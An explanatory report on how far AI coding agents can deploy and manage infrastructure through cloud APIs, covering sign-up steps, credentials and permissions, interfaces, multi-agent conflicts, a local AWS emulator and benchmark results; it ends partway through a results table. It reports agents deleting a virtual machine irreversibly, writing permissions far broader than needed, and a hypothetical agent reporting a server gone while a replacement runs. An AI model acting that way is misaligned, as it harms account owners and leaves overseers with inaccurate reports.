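# How far AI coding agents can use cloud provider APIs without human help

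## What cloud APIs and credentials are, and which steps need a person

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage, databases and networks over the internet from companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Cloudflare. Each provider offers a cloud API, an interface that customers' programs use to create, change and delete these resources. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are language models that write code, run commands and read the results in a loop until they judge the task done. Those commands can include calls to a cloud API, so people have begun to ask agents to put software online as well as write it.

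*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists self-service first among the cloud's essential characteristics, meaning that a customer can obtain computing capacity automatically, "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". This removed the need for a person on the provider's side, but providers still assumed that the customer had someone with an email address, a phone and a bank card who would sign in before any program did. Because of that assumption, agents now run into steps that need a person.

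### Publishing a web app in ten steps

For example, a user might have a small web app with a database, such as a booking page for a tennis club, and tell an agent to put it online at the club's domain. The club already owns the domain name but has no cloud account. The job then has roughly ten steps, and the right-hand column gives the form each one usually takes.

| Step | What has to happen | Ordinary form |
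| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Open an account | Give a name and an email address, enter the code that arrives by email | Web form for a person |
| 2. Prove identity | Enter a code that arrives by phone | Web form for a person |
| 3. Accept terms | Agree to the provider's contract | Web form for a person |
| 4. Add payment | Enter a card | Web form for a person |
| 5. Obtain a token | Create a credential that the agent can use | A person for the first one, API calls for later ones |
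| 6. Create resources | Start a server and a database | API calls |
| 7. Set permissions | Let the app reach the database and the public reach the app | API calls |
| 8. Point the domain | Change the domain's records so that the name leads to the app | API call |
| 9. Test | Open the site, make a booking, read the logs | Web requests and API calls |
| 10. Clean up | Delete whatever the app does not need | API calls |

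Opening an AWS account involves the steps in all of the first four rows. According to AWS's *Getting started with an Amazon Web Services account*, the applicant enters an emailed code, chooses a password, accepts the customer agreement and gives billing details. The applicant can't continue without a valid payment method. AWS may also send a code to the applicant's phone or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from programs. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to a day. These steps tie the account to someone who has agreed to a contract and whom AWS can contact and bill. According to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*, the user remains responsible for whatever the tool does in the user's name, including any charges.

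AWS does not let users create a standalone account by command or API. However, if a company already has an AWS "organization", a group of accounts under one management account, someone signed in to the management account can add a member account with a single API operation, `CreateAccount`. AWS copies the company's name and address from the management account and does not collect a new payment method. An agent with the right credential inside such a company can therefore replace steps 1 to 4 with one call, because a person has already completed them once.

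Providers have also started to build sign-up routes for agents. Cloudflare (2026) announced one in April. In *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP*, Ganglani (2026) relays an AWS employee's report that Claude Code started AWS's newer sign-up from one prompt, and describes the agent as opening the account from start to finish. But AWS has released that sign-up to only a limited number of customers, and under its own instructions the user logs in through Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon and enters an emailed code, so a person is probably still involved near the start.

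A program can do part of step 5, but a person has to do the rest. An API token is a credential for programs, usually limited to certain actions on certain resources. A Cloudflare token, for example, can permit its holder only to read the domain records of one site. For *Cloudflare Hands You a Token*, Lane (2026) wrote a script to find out how much of this step a program could do on Cloudflare. Cloudflare has an API for creating tokens, but a program needs a token to call it. A person has to create the first one by filling in a form on the dashboard, the provider's control page in the browser, as Cloudflare's documentation confirms. Once Lane had pasted in that token, the script could check it, look up the permission it wanted and create a new, narrower token. One visit to the dashboard can therefore be enough for many later tokens. Lane's account covers the ordinary token API, not the agent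 route that Cloudflare had announced that spring.

From step 6 on, no provider needs a person in principle. Two of these steps are less simple than the table suggests. Pointing the domain takes one API call, but if the club manages its domain at a different company from the one that hosts the app, the agent needs a second credential, and someone has to repeat step 5 there. Cleaning up also takes only a few calls, but a call that deletes the bookings database looks much like one that deletes a leftover test server. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not extend to actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

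### How an agent's request reaches the provider

An API call is a message that names an operation, gives its details and includes a credential. For example, to create a Cloudflare token, a program sends a request to the address `/user/tokens` with a name for the new token and a list of permissions, and puts its existing token in the header. AWS has more than 15,000 operations. People rarely write these messages by hand, and an agent can produce them in several other ways.

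The simplest way to call a cloud API is through a command-line tool, a program that turns a typed command into an API call. AWS's is the AWS CLI. Agents can use it easily because they already work in the terminal. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that Claude can do whatever they can do from the command line. Each command takes effect immediately. After forty commands the club has a working site, but the agent's transcript may be the only description of what the site consists of.

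The alternative is infrastructure as code, in which the agent writes files describing the server, database and permissions to create, and a tool such as Terraform or AWS CDK makes the API calls. The user can read the files before anything is created, and the same tool can later delete everything it created, which makes step 10 much safer. AWS says agents tend to use the command line by default, and in the instructions it supplies for coding agents, described in *Rules files*, it asks them to prefer infrastructure as code.

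The third way is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Through MCP, an agent calls tools offered by a separate program, the MCP server. A model without tools can only list steps for the user to carry out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). For a large cloud API, one tool per operation would leave the agent with hundreds of descriptions to read before it did anything. A common remedy is to offer just two tools, one that searches the API's documentation and one that runs code against the API (Shivanandhan, 2026, *How to Build AI Agents That Can Control Cloud Infrastructure*). AWS's own MCP server has a single tool that can execute any AWS operation.

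The agent's choice among these has little effect on what it is allowed to do. Connecting through MCP is more convenient but gives the agent no new rights. AWS's MCP server, for example, acts with the user's existing credentials, just as the command-line tool does, and the provider applies the same permissions to both.

Anthropic divides the loop that drives a coding agent into three phases, which blend into one another: gather context, take action and verify results. For the tennis club, the agent might read the app's code to see which database it expects, create that database, try to connect, read the error message, change a network setting and try again. The model chooses each action based on what it learned from the last, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the commands and returns the output. The agent may chain dozens of actions before it stops. *Unrolling the Codex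 agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex CLI as a local agent, one that runs on the user's own machine, and Claude Code can run there as well. If the user has already signed in to AWS in the terminal where the agent runs, the agent can usually use that sign-in without being given credentials separately.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

For every request, a cloud provider checks who is making it (authentication) and whether that party is allowed to do what it asks (authorization). A valid credential establishes only who is making the request. Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud service that stores identities and makes these decisions.

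Identity and access management (IAM) in an AWS account starts with the root user, the identity that opened the account and has full access to it. The root user can create other identities with fewer rights and define roles, sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A permission names an action and the resources it applies to. The provider refuses any action that no permission allows. Cloudflare checks a token's explicit prohibitions first, then its explicit permissions, and refuses everything else.

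Step 7 of the web-app task is writing such rules for the app itself, and the amount of work depends on the type of AWS account. With a traditional account, the customer has to write all of them. With the newer kind, code inside a project can reach every resource in that project by default, and nothing is open to the public until someone makes it so, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*. The agent then has much less to write, but the club has less control over what its app can access.

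Credentials differ in how long they last. An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret, and it never expires. AWS recommends using short-term credentials where possible. A program gets these by assuming a role, and they expire automatically. A thief can use a stolen access key until somebody notices and deletes it, and agents handle files, logs and transcripts where a key can easily end up.

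However, a person or a program has to renew credentials that expire. AWS has made this fairly easy. Its `aws login` command replaces the credentials every 15 minutes and keeps a session going for up to 12 hours. For a coding tool connected to one of the newer projects, AWS can renew the 12-hour access for 90 days. Each renewal opens a browser window, but the user doesn't have to do anything in it. After 90 days a person has to grant access again, so an agent that looks after the tennis club's site all year would need its owner to do this about four times.

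That grant resembles OAuth, a standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf. The program sends the user to the provider's sign-in page, the user agrees to the access, and the program receives a token without seeing the password. AWS accepts OAuth for its MCP server, as an alternative to credentials stored on the user's machine. Many accounts also require multi-factor sign-in, meaning a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Both work well when someone is at the screen. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, a June 2026 announcement by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, lists OAuth pages, dashboards, copied tokens and multi-factor prompts among the things that stop agents from deploying. It describes these as annoying for an agent that works beside a developer and "a hard stop" for one that runs in the background. The three were launching a product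 that gets around the problem, so they had reason to exaggerate it, but the contrast holds because a developer at the screen can approve a consent page in seconds, while an unattended agent may have to wait all night for someone to do so.

### Limits of ability and limits of authority

An agent can fail at a cloud task because it does the work badly or because nobody has given it permission. These failures need different fixes, but they can look the same to a user who sees only that their website isn't up.

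Step 7 is an example of a limit of ability. When AWS launched its MCP server for general use in May 2026, it wrote that agents asked to build infrastructure produce IAM policies (documents that list permissions) that are "far broader than necessary". AWS gave no figures and was promoting a remedy, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens. For example, an agent setting up the booking page could let the app delete the entire database when the app only needs to read and write bookings. Nothing prevents the agent from writing a narrower policy. The site still works and the test in step 9 passes, so no error message appears.

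A missing permission usually produces an explicit error. In *How do i fix ec2:DescribeFpgaImages error in aws cli?*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user had configured a key and a region correctly and asked AWS for a list of certain machine images. AWS authenticated the user, whose name appears in the error, but did not authorize the request, because "no identity-based policy allows the ec2:DescribeFpgaImages action". Any agent with the same credential would have got the same error, however capable it was. Only someone with the power to change the user's permissions could help. The user tried to add a policy but could not find one that fitted, so knowledge was a problem as well as permission.

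Like the provider, the agent's own software can withhold authority. It may pause and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow a particular action. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Users can set approval requirements separately from credentials, so an agent may hold a token that can delete a database and still have to ask before deleting it.

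Most of the steps that providers designed for a person are also limits on the agent's authority. Ticking the box under a customer agreement takes no skill, but AWS wants it ticked by someone it can hold to the agreement, and using a more capable model does not change who that is.

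## How a coding agent carries out a cloud task

Suppose the tennis club's agent already has a credential with every permission it needs, so only steps 6 to 10 are left. The agent works through them in the same loop it uses to fix a failing test.

### From the first command to a working site

To create the database, the agent first has to find the right command. It learned the common ones in training and can look up the rest, because most command-line tools print instructions when run with `--help`. The shortened, invented session below shows what might happen next. The agent runs the lines that begin with a dollar sign, and the indented lines are the output.

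```
$ aws rds create-db-instance --db-instance-identifier club-db \
      --engine postgres --db-instance-class db.t4g.micro ...
    "DBInstanceStatus": "creating"

$ aws rds wait db-instance-available --db-instance-identifier club-db
    (no output; finishes after 6 minutes)

$ ssh club-server "psql -h club-db.example.com -U club -c 'select 1'"
    connection to server failed: Connection timed out

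$ aws ec2 describe-security-groups --group-ids sg-database
    (open only to machines in the same group)

$ aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress --group-id sg-database \
      --protocol tcp --port 5432 --source-group sg-server
    "Return": true

$ ssh club-server "psql -h club-db.example.com -U club -c 'select 1'"
    1
```

AWS responds to the first command almost immediately with the status `creating`, which means it has accepted the request but the database is not usable yet. Loading the bookings table now would fail, so the agent runs a `wait` command, which checks the status repeatedly until it changes.

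Then the agent tries to connect to the database from the club's server, and the connection times out. AWS reports no error, since the database is available and AWS has not refused any request. The time-out message comes from the database client and could be caused by a firewall rule, a wrong address or a server on a different network. The agent checks the firewall rules (AWS calls a set of them a security group), finds that the server's group is missing, adds it and tries again. The connection now succeeds, but it would also have succeeded with a rule that let in every address on the internet, so the agent's test doesn't show that the fix is safe.

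The rest of the job follows the same pattern. *How I Deploy My SaaS With an AI Agent* (Kouka, 2026), an October account by a developer who runs a small subscription product, describes a real sequence close to steps 8 and 9. Kouka asks the agent to put the app and its API at two addresses and check that everything responds. The agent creates the domain records, copies a new configuration file to the server, and tests it on a copy with the web server's own checking command before reloading the live web server. It then requests the site with `curl`, a tool that fetches web addresses, and checks the status code. Kouka approves each command but doesn't write any of them. If a step fails, the agent uses the error message to find and correct the problem, then repeats the step.

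Checking the site from outside matters because a server can be running while the site returns errors. A request to the public address tests the domain record, the certificate, the web server and the app at once. To test whether a member can book a court, the agent also has to make a booking and read it back.

Agents can also do much of the work inside a rented server, without the cloud API. In *Deploying to Production with AI Agents*, Dubach describes asking Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to install a link shortener on a new virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A virtual machine is a server that runs as software on a larger physical one. Cursor connected to the machine, installed the dependencies, configured the web server, and set up a database and the certificate. Dubach was "honestly surprised" that Cursor did more than write out commands.

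### What each interface shows the agent

The agent in the session above used the command line, but it could have done the same work through a software library (code that a program calls to reach the cloud API), infrastructure as code, an MCP server or the provider's dashboard in a browser. These methods differ in how much the agent learns from each action and in what tends to go wrong.

| Interface | What the agent sees | How it tends to fail |
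| --- | --- | --- |
| Command line | Text output, built-in help, and an exit code that signals success or failure | Each command takes effect at once, so a job that stops halfway leaves stray resources |
| Software library | Structured replies and errors inside a program the agent writes | A bug in the program can look like a cloud problem, and a loop can repeat a mistake many times |
| Infrastructure as code | A plan of what the tool will create, change and delete | The provider can refuse a step of a plan that looked fine, and the tool may not know about changes made elsewhere |
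| MCP server | A list of tools, with the inputs each one expects | Long lists use up the model's working memory, and some operations may have no tool |
| Browser | Pages designed for people, as screenshots or page text | It is slow, and a new layout, a pop-up or a sign-in page can stop the agent |

Kouka's rule is "CLI first, API second, MCP third, browser last." A command-line tool has built-in documentation, prints text, signals failure with an exit code and chains easily with other commands. In *MCPs, CLIs, and skills*, jngiam similarly argues that an agent can fetch, filter and reformat data in one line, where MCP would need separate tool calls, with the model reading each result in between.

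Some evidence suggests that the choice between a command-line tool and the raw API affects success as well as convenience. Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, quoted by Willison (2026) in January, found that cheap, fast models could reliably use a service through a command-line tool, while only the expensive models of the time could manage the raw API. Even those needed more turns and used many more tokens. Today's cheap models are better, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the extra turns still add to the bill when an agent repeats the same job every night.

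MCP got a poor reputation among some developers for a related reason, which is that loading a server can use up much of the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. Haldar's *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* reports that GitHub's MCP server, with about 70 tools, took up roughly a third of the window. The two-tool design described earlier avoids most of this usage.

MCP has advantages that Kouka's ordering leaves out. Speakeasy, an API tools company, points out in *MCP vs CLI* that every MCP tool declares the inputs it expects, and that the protocol defines how to sign in, whereas each command-line tool has its own method. Someone who never opens a terminal can therefore connect a service from a chat window. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends using MCP to limit an agent to a short list of deployment actions, with "deploy", "status" and "roll back" offered as separate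 tools for each environment. This only works if the agent has no other way in, because an agent that also has a terminal with a broad credential can ignore the list.

Kouka's order makes sense for one developer whose laptop is already signed in to everything, but a company with many agents and a cautious security team might reasonably reverse part of it.

AWS's deploy-on-aws plugin combines two of the interfaces. It works in Claude Code and Cursor and starts when a user types something like "deploy to AWS". TechInformed lists its five steps:

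1. Analyze the code to see what the app needs.
2. Recommend AWS services, with reasons.
3. Estimate the cost.
4. Write infrastructure as code, in AWS CDK or CloudFormation (AWS's own format).
5. Deploy, once the user has confirmed.

The plugin can connect to three MCP servers, one for AWS's documentation, one for current prices and one for guidance on infrastructure as code. The agent uses MCP to look things up and infrastructure as code to build. For the tennis club, step 3 may be the most useful, because the treasurer can object to the expected monthly bill before the agent creates the database.

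AWS said that the plugin did in "less than 10 minutes" a task that would otherwise have taken hours of reading and writing. The example is the vendor's own and includes no count of failed attempts, so it shows only what a good run looks like. AWS also told users to review the generated code for security, cost and resilience and to scan it with security tools, which would add to the ten minutes. It advised using such plugins to speed up a developer's work, not to replace the developer's judgment.

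### Why cloud work differs from editing files

Coding agents learned to work on files. If an agent breaks a source file, it sees the failing test within seconds and restores the old version. No one else is editing the agent's copy, and a bad edit costs nothing. In the cloud, a mistake can take longer to show up, be hard to undo and cost money, and other people or programs may be changing the same resources.

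Errors are a good place to see the difference. Levelbrook's *The Agent Can Deploy. Credentials Were the Hard Part* (2026) is a first-hand account of an agent that has put more than forty projects online through Cloudflare, from a terminal and without anyone watching. A deployment takes one command. What cost time was a handful of errors that pointed in the wrong direction:

- Without an account number in its settings, Cloudflare's command-line tool fails with a complaint that it can't list the user's accounts. The tool is trying to look the number up, and a token restricted to deployment may not do that. The more carefully someone has limited the token, the more confusing the failure. The fix is to supply the number.
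- Cloudflare has two addresses for checking whether a token works, one for tokens that belong to a user and one for tokens that belong to an account. At the wrong one, a perfectly good token comes back as invalid. The natural response is to create another, which then fails in the same way.
- By default, Cloudflare routes traffic for a new domain record through its own servers. If the club's server is trying to get a certificate by answering a challenge at that address, Cloudflare answers instead and the certificate authority refuses. The error looks like a fault in the club's web server.

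Levelbrook assumes an agent will not diagnose the certificate problem, so it supplies the right default in advance. This may underestimate current models, which can search for an error message and try alternatives. But each wrong guess in the cloud takes minutes and may leave something behind, such as an unused token or a stray record.

Quotas are another problem that an agent doesn't face when it edits files. Providers limit how many processors a customer can rent in a region, and a private network has a fixed supply of addresses. An agent can write a correct request and still fail because something else in the account has used up the allowance. Retrying doesn't help, so somebody has to delete something or ask the provider for more.

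Some mistakes are also hard to undo. A bad version of the booking page is easy to fix by deploying again, but a bad change to the domain's records can stop the club's email, and messages may be lost before anyone notices. A database deleted without a backup can't be recovered. The opposite problem is that unused resources accumulate when nobody deletes them. When publishing became almost free, Levelbrook published a great deal, and a later clear-out found about eighteen deployments with no current purpose. Deleting them was guesswork, since someone might still be using one. Levelbrook's remedy was a file listing each deployment's address and purpose, which the agent has to update whenever it changes the hosting. The same neglect would be expensive with servers and databases that bill by the hour.

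### Two agents and one virtual machine

Several people, programs and agents can change the same cloud account at the same time. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft and the University of Illinois, describes how this can go wrong even when each agent's actions look sensible. Agent A has to destroy a virtual machine for good, while agent B has to replace the same machine by destroying it and creating a new one. At the tennis club, A might be cutting costs while B moves the server to a newer operating system.

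If B's request arrives first, it destroys the machine and A's request fails. B then creates the replacement, but A keeps retrying because its task is unfinished, and eventually it destroys the new machine. If A's request arrives first, B's request to destroy the machine fails. B finds that the machine is already gone and creates the replacement, so the club keeps paying for a server that someone had decided to remove.

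The outcome depends on which request arrived first and how often each agent retried. If A instead treated "no such machine" as success and stopped, B's replacement would survive, but A would report that the server was gone while the replacement was running. Neither agent knows that somebody else wants something different, and the provider's error message doesn't include that information.

Li and colleagues argue that more capable models would not solve this, because a model can only reason from the information it gets. The provider has the state of every resource but no information about what anyone is trying to achieve, while each agent has only its own goal. Existing tools don't supply the missing information. Infrastructure as code works out which of its own changes can run in parallel, but it does not account for concurrent changes from other workflows. A single lock on the whole account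 would prevent conflicts but would make unrelated jobs wait for one another.

The proposed remedy is CloudWeaver, a layer between the agents and the provider's API that intercepts each call. It keeps a graph of all the cloud resources and their dependencies, and shows each agent only the part relevant to its task. For every request, it works out what would change, then takes two more steps before passing the request on.

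CloudWeaver locks the resources that a request affects. A call that creates a virtual machine gets exclusive control of the new machine and a weaker lock on its network, so other agents can still add machines to that network but can't delete it in the meantime. CloudWeaver also reserves capacity. If the region allows ten processors and running or pending requests account for eight, it allows a request for two and blocks a request for four. A blocked request never reaches the provider. Instead, the agent receives a report that identifies the conflicting resource and the purpose of the conflicting operation, so agent A could learn that agent B is replacing the machine and stop to ask which operation should take priority.

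In a preliminary test on Azure, Li and colleagues ran six operations from three sessions. Two of the sessions each tried to add a subnet (a subdivision of a network) to the same network at the same time. Azure doesn't allow this, although the order of the requests doesn't show it.

| Method | Time | Operations completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| Everything that looks independent at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
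| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

In the parallel run, Azure rejected the sixth operation with an HTTP 409 (Conflict) error and a message that another operation was in progress. CloudWeaver required only the two subnet requests to run one after the other, and it finished 22.6% faster than the run that did every operation one at a time.

This is a small result, and the evidence for the problem seems stronger so far than the evidence for the solution. Six calls in one run show that the mechanism can work, but an agent that read Azure's fairly clear message could have waited a few seconds and succeeded on its own. The test also left out the destroy-and-replace case, which looks harder. A CloudWeaver transaction covers one API call, while B's replacement takes two, so A might still act between them unless a policy or the conflict report stops it. The researchers did check the locking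 protocol formally, including a proof that requests can't block each other forever, and they describe an interface where agents submit whole plans as a later step. Changes made outside CloudWeaver would also bypass its locks, and it would detect them only afterwards.

### Practising on a local copy of AWS

An agent can avoid many of these risks by practising on a local emulator. On November 11, 2026, Amazon released AWS Emulator, a free program that imitates AWS on the user's own machine. The agent sends its usual commands to a local address, and the emulator returns the replies or errors that AWS would give. The agent needs no account or AWS credential, and nothing it creates in the emulator incurs AWS charges.

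Coding agents also built the emulator. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes first prompting Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to write tests using the AWS command line, correct the tests until they passed against real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. After 15 minutes, Kiro had a passable version of one service, a message queue. Goldberg had it attempt the rest of AWS over a weekend, but turning the result into a product took much longer. Goldberg's team has not written or reviewed any of the code.

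The middle part of the prompt matters most because it makes real AWS the standard for correct behavior. Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, gives the example of a queue that hides a message from other readers for a set time after one reader receives it. Once a test of that rule passes on real AWS, it records how AWS behaves, so if the same test fails on the emulator, the emulator doesn't match AWS.

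The emulator had many gaps at launch. It covers more than 200 services but passed only 56% of its own tests, as Dobler (2026) reported the next day in *AWS veröffentlicht einen Emulator für lokale Cloud-Tests*. Within five days, the score had risen from 56.5% to 69.4%, according to patricet (2026) in *AWS Emulator, hands-on*. In patricet's own trial with a small application, 66 of 72 checks passed, but Terraform had problems. patricet recommends using the emulator now for everyday tests but waiting before replaying a full infrastructure on it. The emulator is changing so quickly that these figures may already be out of date.

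For the tennis club, the agent could use the emulator to practice creating the database, uploading files and deleting everything again, and so find misspelled options and missing steps before anyone opened an account. If it deleted the wrong thing, it could restart the emulator and begin again with nothing left over, since the emulator keeps all its data in memory.

Other parts of the job would get little or no testing. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026), AWS warns that the emulator does not evaluate IAM policies as AWS does and does not model behavior across accounts or regions. It is strongest on operations that configure services. Its support varies for infrastructure as code and for operations on the data inside services. It returns a 501 error for requests it can't handle, so the agent can at least tell that the gap is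 in the emulator.

The emulator's weakness on IAM matters most. Commands that run perfectly on the emulator could fail on AWS because the credential lacks a permission, or they could succeed on both with a policy that gives the app far too much access. Rehearsal therefore helps the agent write correct calls but shows very little about what the agent or the app is permitted to do. According to patricet, the emulator also responds in milliseconds, so an agent that forgets to wait for a slow database may not discover the mistake until it uses a real one. Confirming that the club's domain leads to the site requires a request over the internet.

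Sivasubramanian acknowledges that simulation has limits. About twenty years ago, an Amazon team used a simulated network to test a service that coordinates servers. They could drop messages and reorder events in the simulation, which helped them fix most of the service's timing bugs, but they then found different ones in the real environment.

### Providers' interest in agents as customers

Hosting companies now advertise directly to agents' users. Railway offers a one-command setup for Claude Code, Codex and other agents. Its page shows a sample session in which an agent deploys an app, adds a database, traces a crash to a missing package and redeploys the app. Laravel, which makes a popular web framework and sells hosting for it, has wrapped its entire cloud API in a 400-line script that an agent can run once it has a token. Google released a command-line tool for building and deploying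 AI agents in April. *Agents CLI in Agent Platform* (Cheung, Ippolito and Secchi, 2026) gives as one reason for the tool the time and tokens that coding assistants waste on reading documentation.

All of these companies earn money when an agent deploys something, and a sample session on a sales page will show the agent succeeding. The products show that providers expect agents to bring them business, but not what share of databases or deployments agents create. Even a published share could mislead, because a provider could choose a flattering measure and because a count of everything created would include many things that nobody uses, as Levelbrook's clear-out suggests.

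## How well agents build and repair infrastructure in tests

Researchers measure how often agents succeed by giving several models the same tasks and checking the state of the infrastructure afterward. None of these tests requires an agent to open an account or wait for an approval, so the scores reflect only the agents' ability to do the tasks.

Only two of the main published tests used a real provider's API, and they ran models from 2025 or earlier. The tests of newer models ran on machines and clusters that the researchers managed themselves. Readers therefore have to combine both kinds of test to estimate how well today's best agents handle AWS or Azure.

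### Azure tasks with 17,000 tools to choose from

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) connected agents to a real Azure subscription. It turned every operation in Azure's API into an MCP tool, 16,837 in all, and added about 1,700 more for office software such as a chat service and a code host. Many of the Azure tools are awkward to call. To create a virtual machine, for example, the agent must first create the network and other resources the machine depends on, then pass in the details of each. Some calls need as many as 39 inputs.

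The agent reached all of these tools through a version of the two-tool design described earlier. Its search tool converts the agent's query and every tool description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the closest matches. The wording of the query matters a great deal, because the description of a task often has little in common with the description of the tool it needs. For example, backing up a storage account can require a tool for assigning roles, which a search for "backup" may not find.

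On 175 office tasks in the same test, searching with the task description found 16% of the needed tools among the first 20 results. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries step by step, it found 45% while retrieving fewer tools. Stronger models also used a tool's inputs to identify which other tools they needed first. For example, GPT-5 found the tool for sending a message, which required a username, and then searched for a way to look one up. GPT-4.1 usually did this only after an error.

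The results on the office tasks also support Kouka's advice to use the browser last. GPT-5 completed 40% of the tasks through a text-based browser, at an average cost of $2.20 per task, and 42% with the searchable tools, at $0.85 per task.

The Azure tests had ten simple tasks and seven composite ones. A simple task required one action on one resource, such as adding a tag or deleting a virtual machine. A composite task gave the agent a broader goal, such as repairing a broken to-do list app that used a database, a secrets store and server code. The agent got credit only if Azure ended up in the required state and the app worked.

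| Model | Simple tasks completed (of 10) | Composite tasks completed (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 (each) | 9 | 1 |
| o3 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

Models failed the composite tasks largely because they troubleshot poorly. They assumed a problem had the most common cause, often a missing permission, without checking. When the account had no quota left for one kind of resource, they didn't try another region or another kind. They changed Azure's access settings but not the application code that depended on them, and often didn't check whether the app worked afterwards. The same models were often more methodical on the office tasks, where they tested their solutions and tried alternatives. GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which can't be undone, and agents have made similar mistakes in real accounts.

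Seven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since one success in seven is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to above 50%. All six models date from 2025, and newer models have repaired broken multi-server systems at much higher rates, though in tests that didn't use Azure's API.

### Writing infrastructure code

Three other studies asked models to write infrastructure as code, but they defined success differently. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, all at AWS, 2026) had models edit existing AWS CDK projects. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) studied the errors in Terraform files that GPT-4o wrote from descriptions. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had models write CloudFormation templates and then tried to deploy them.

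| Study | What counts as success | Where the code ran | Best first attempt | Best result with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarasova and colleagues, 100 tasks | The edited project passes unit tests | No cloud; the tests read the template that CDK generates | 34% | 65%, after one round of feedback |
| Nekrasov and colleagues, 458 tasks | Terraform accepts the files, and they match a specification of what the user wanted | LocalStack, an emulator of AWS | 27.1% | 62.6%, with reference material added |
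| Zhang and colleagues, 153 tasks | AWS creates everything in the template | A real AWS account, emptied after each test | 30.2% | 95.5%, within 15 tries |

The first-attempt results look poor, but they are weak evidence of what a coding agent can do in late 2026. The SWE-InfraBench paper is dated June 2026, but Tarasova and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, and the newest model tested came out in May of that year. Agents also work in a loop, which makes a first attempt an artificial measure and the last column more informative.

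The Terraform study helps explain why retrying works so well. Of GPT-4o's 458 scripts, 288 failed Terraform's own checks, producing 774 errors. In 94.5% of these errors, the script broke the rules about which settings a resource accepts or requires. The most common mistakes were using a setting the resource doesn't have (326 cases) and leaving out a required one (140). Terraform's error messages identify the setting and the line in each case, so an agent can look up the correct setting and fix the script.

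Terraform gives no error message when a file builds the wrong thing. Of the 170 scripts that passed its checks, 46 didn't match the user's request. Some left out a necessary resource, and others used an unsuitable one. Adding reference material about AWS resources got many more scripts through the technical checks, but their match with the user's intent stopped improving.

The study also found faults in its test, which came from an earlier benchmark. Only 59% of the benchmark's reference answers passed Terraform's planning step, and 117 of its 458 checking scripts contained errors or were too strict. The study used a corrected version, but the low scores that people quote from the original benchmark are probably partly due to these faults.

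Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on deployment because they tested templates on AWS itself. The six models succeeded about 25% of the time at first. When a template failed, the model first received a general notice and then the full error message, with up to six tries at each of three stages (formatting, syntax and deployment). After 15 tries in total, the average had risen to about 75%, and the two Claude models were above 90%. Among templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed when AWS tried to create the resources, so a syntax check alone would have passed many templates that don't work.

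The most frequent error was a blank where the template needed a value, such as the name of a network. The models seemed to be writing as if the network already existed and the user would fill in its name. Claude 3.5 needed an average of 4.55 tries when given the whole conversation, compared with 5.41 when given only the latest template and error. Without the history, models tended to bring back mistakes they had already fixed.

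A template that deploys can still be wrong or unsafe. In a sample of 51 templates, only about a quarter contained all the resources and settings that an expert had listed as required. A security scanner found that the deployable templates passed 75.3% of its individual checks on average, but only 8.4% of the templates with relevant checks passed every one. This is a strict standard, because one broken rule fails a template and a small organization could tolerate some violations. The result still supports AWS's complaint that agents write permissions far broader than necessary, at least for older models. The models had used error messages to get their templates accepted by AWS, but AWS accepts many insecure configurations.

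### Twelve repair jobs on real machines

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, published in August 2026 and revised in October) is the most informative test of newer models. It tested 18 pairs of an agent program and a model, such as Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 12 tasks with three attempts each. In most tasks, the agent has to repair a broken system. One task is to remove a crashed machine from a database that runs across several servers, without losing data, and another is to set up Ceph, a storage system spread over many machines. The agent works without human help, usually for up to 30 minutes per attempt, and each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the system.

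No task used a managed cloud service, and the agents had root access (full administrator rights) on the machines, so they didn't have to deal with IAM policies or provider quotas. For the tennis club, these results apply mainly to work inside the server and the database, and much less to the API calls that create them. The researchers plan to expand the test to 40 to 60 tasks, emphasizing managed services at AWS and Azure.

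Each task has between 4 and 26 checks, and most of the scores are weighted by difficulty. If a share p of all attempts passed a check, its weight is (1 − p) + 0.1, which ranges from 0.1 when every attempt passes to 1.1 when none does. In the researchers' example, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53, compared with 0.875 under a simple average. A mean score of 89.2% is therefore harder to reach than it would be with a simple average.

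| Agent and model | Mean score | Perfect attempts (of 36) | Tasks perfect at least once (of 12) | Estimated cost of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 89.2% | 28 | 10 | $57.82 |
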